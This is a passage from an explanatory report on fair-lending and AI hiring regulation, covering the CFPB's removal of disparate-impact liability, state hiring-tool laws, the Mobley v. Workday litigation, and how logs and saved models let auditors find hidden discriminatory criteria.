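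A larger change concerns disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2026, the CFPB removed this "effects test" from its lending rules and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the agency had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

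A law limited to intentional discrimination would seldom apply to hidden criteria, because nobody intended them. Under such a law, a lender also has less legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model or to record the search.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to challenge the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

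Another rule, from May 2026, reduces the data available to auditors. Lenders' reports on small business loans will no longer include prices or the reasons for denials, and will use broader categories for race and ethnicity.

### State rules on hiring

The federal government has also pulled back from disparate-impact enforcement in employment, but applicants can still sue because Congress wrote the principle into the employment statute. Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable for using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, whatever their intent. They must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. The state has postponed the detailed rules on how to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating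 AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

A ban on using zip codes is easy to check when zip code is one column in a table, but harder to apply to a model that reads whole CVs, where a school or past employer can reveal much the same information.

From October 2027, Connecticut's law will require employers to disclose a hiring tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, it does not require a bias audit, and legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give people the core reasons for an adverse decision. But courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case.

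Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep the data from automated decision systems for four years.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California shows what can happen when such records are missing or incomplete. In 2023, job applicants began a proposed class action against Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. They allege that its AI tools discriminate against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

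In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the amended claims against Workday to proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One claim is that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if the software uses no protected traits as inputs, that would not answer the claim about proxies, because an employment gap is not itself a protected trait. The judge has not decided whether the software penalises such gaps.

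More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group, and to refuse to let potentially millions of other applicants do so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments, several of which turn on what the records contain:

- Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the 15,000.
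- The data that the plaintiffs obtained from the company include no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.
- The three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

A log of which features processed each application, and with what settings, would settle the first point. To settle the second, someone would have to link the applications to the applicants' ages. The people who joined the lawsuit could supply their own ages, but not those of the younger applicants they competed against.

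Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at both sets of employers. If the employers were otherwise similar and older applicants did worse only where a feature was on, the feature would be a likely cause. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

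### Access for independent researchers

The AI Act's technical documentation goes to public authorities and to the bodies that certify systems, so even complete records may be unavailable to researchers. A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to examine hiring or credit systems.

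Researchers can still test a system from outside, as Privacy International did with its trial accounts. In the United States, they used to risk prosecution if they created false profiles against a website's terms of service. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington concluded that such tests of hiring websites would not violate the federal computer crime law. Christo Wilson, who led the external audit of pymetrics, was one of the plaintiffs. Companies can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

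### Complying with the rules while the criterion stays hidden

A company can complete every record honestly and still have a model with a hidden criterion. Marlow's entries might all be accurate, but if its model also favours people who write short sentences and nobody at Marlow knows this, the records will omit it and still pass a regulator's check that every entry is present.

Documentation could make matters worse. Managers may treat a thick file as proof that the model is sound. If a court can count anti-bias testing in an employer's favour, the employer has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass and avoid the others. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to list the criteria they didn't test, and by having someone else choose some of the tests.

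Records make it possible to find the criterion later, which is the best reply to the objection. Because pymetrics had kept its records, Bommasani and colleagues could find disparities years afterwards that two earlier checks had missed. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise depended on a hospital that had stored both the risk scores and the patients' laboratory results. Nobody could do the same for Amazon's recruiting tool, because the company published no data.

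In both successful cases, however, the researchers had access to the records. A log that stays inside the company helps only if someone there wants to investigate or a court orders its release. The log must also contain the relevant property, but pymetrics had no record of race for most of its applicants.

Keeping logs for longer also lets an audit detect smaller disparities, because the smallest detectable disparity shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, while California requires four years. If applications arrive at a steady rate, six months of logs contain an eighth as many decisions as four years of logs, so the smallest detectable disparity is nearly three times as large.

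A saved copy of the model avoids some of these limits, because a later auditor can submit new cases to it, including cases that were rare or absent in the log. The auditor can also use methods that didn't exist when the company built the system. Marlow's original team tested four criteria by hand, but a later auditor could run hundreds of paired tests on the saved model.

Good records can help some people who were wrongly refused a job or loan, even if the error is discovered long after they needed it. If Marlow learned in 2029 that its model had penalised short sentences since 2027, it could correct the model, rerun the logged applications and invite the people it had wrongly rejected to apply for current vacancies.
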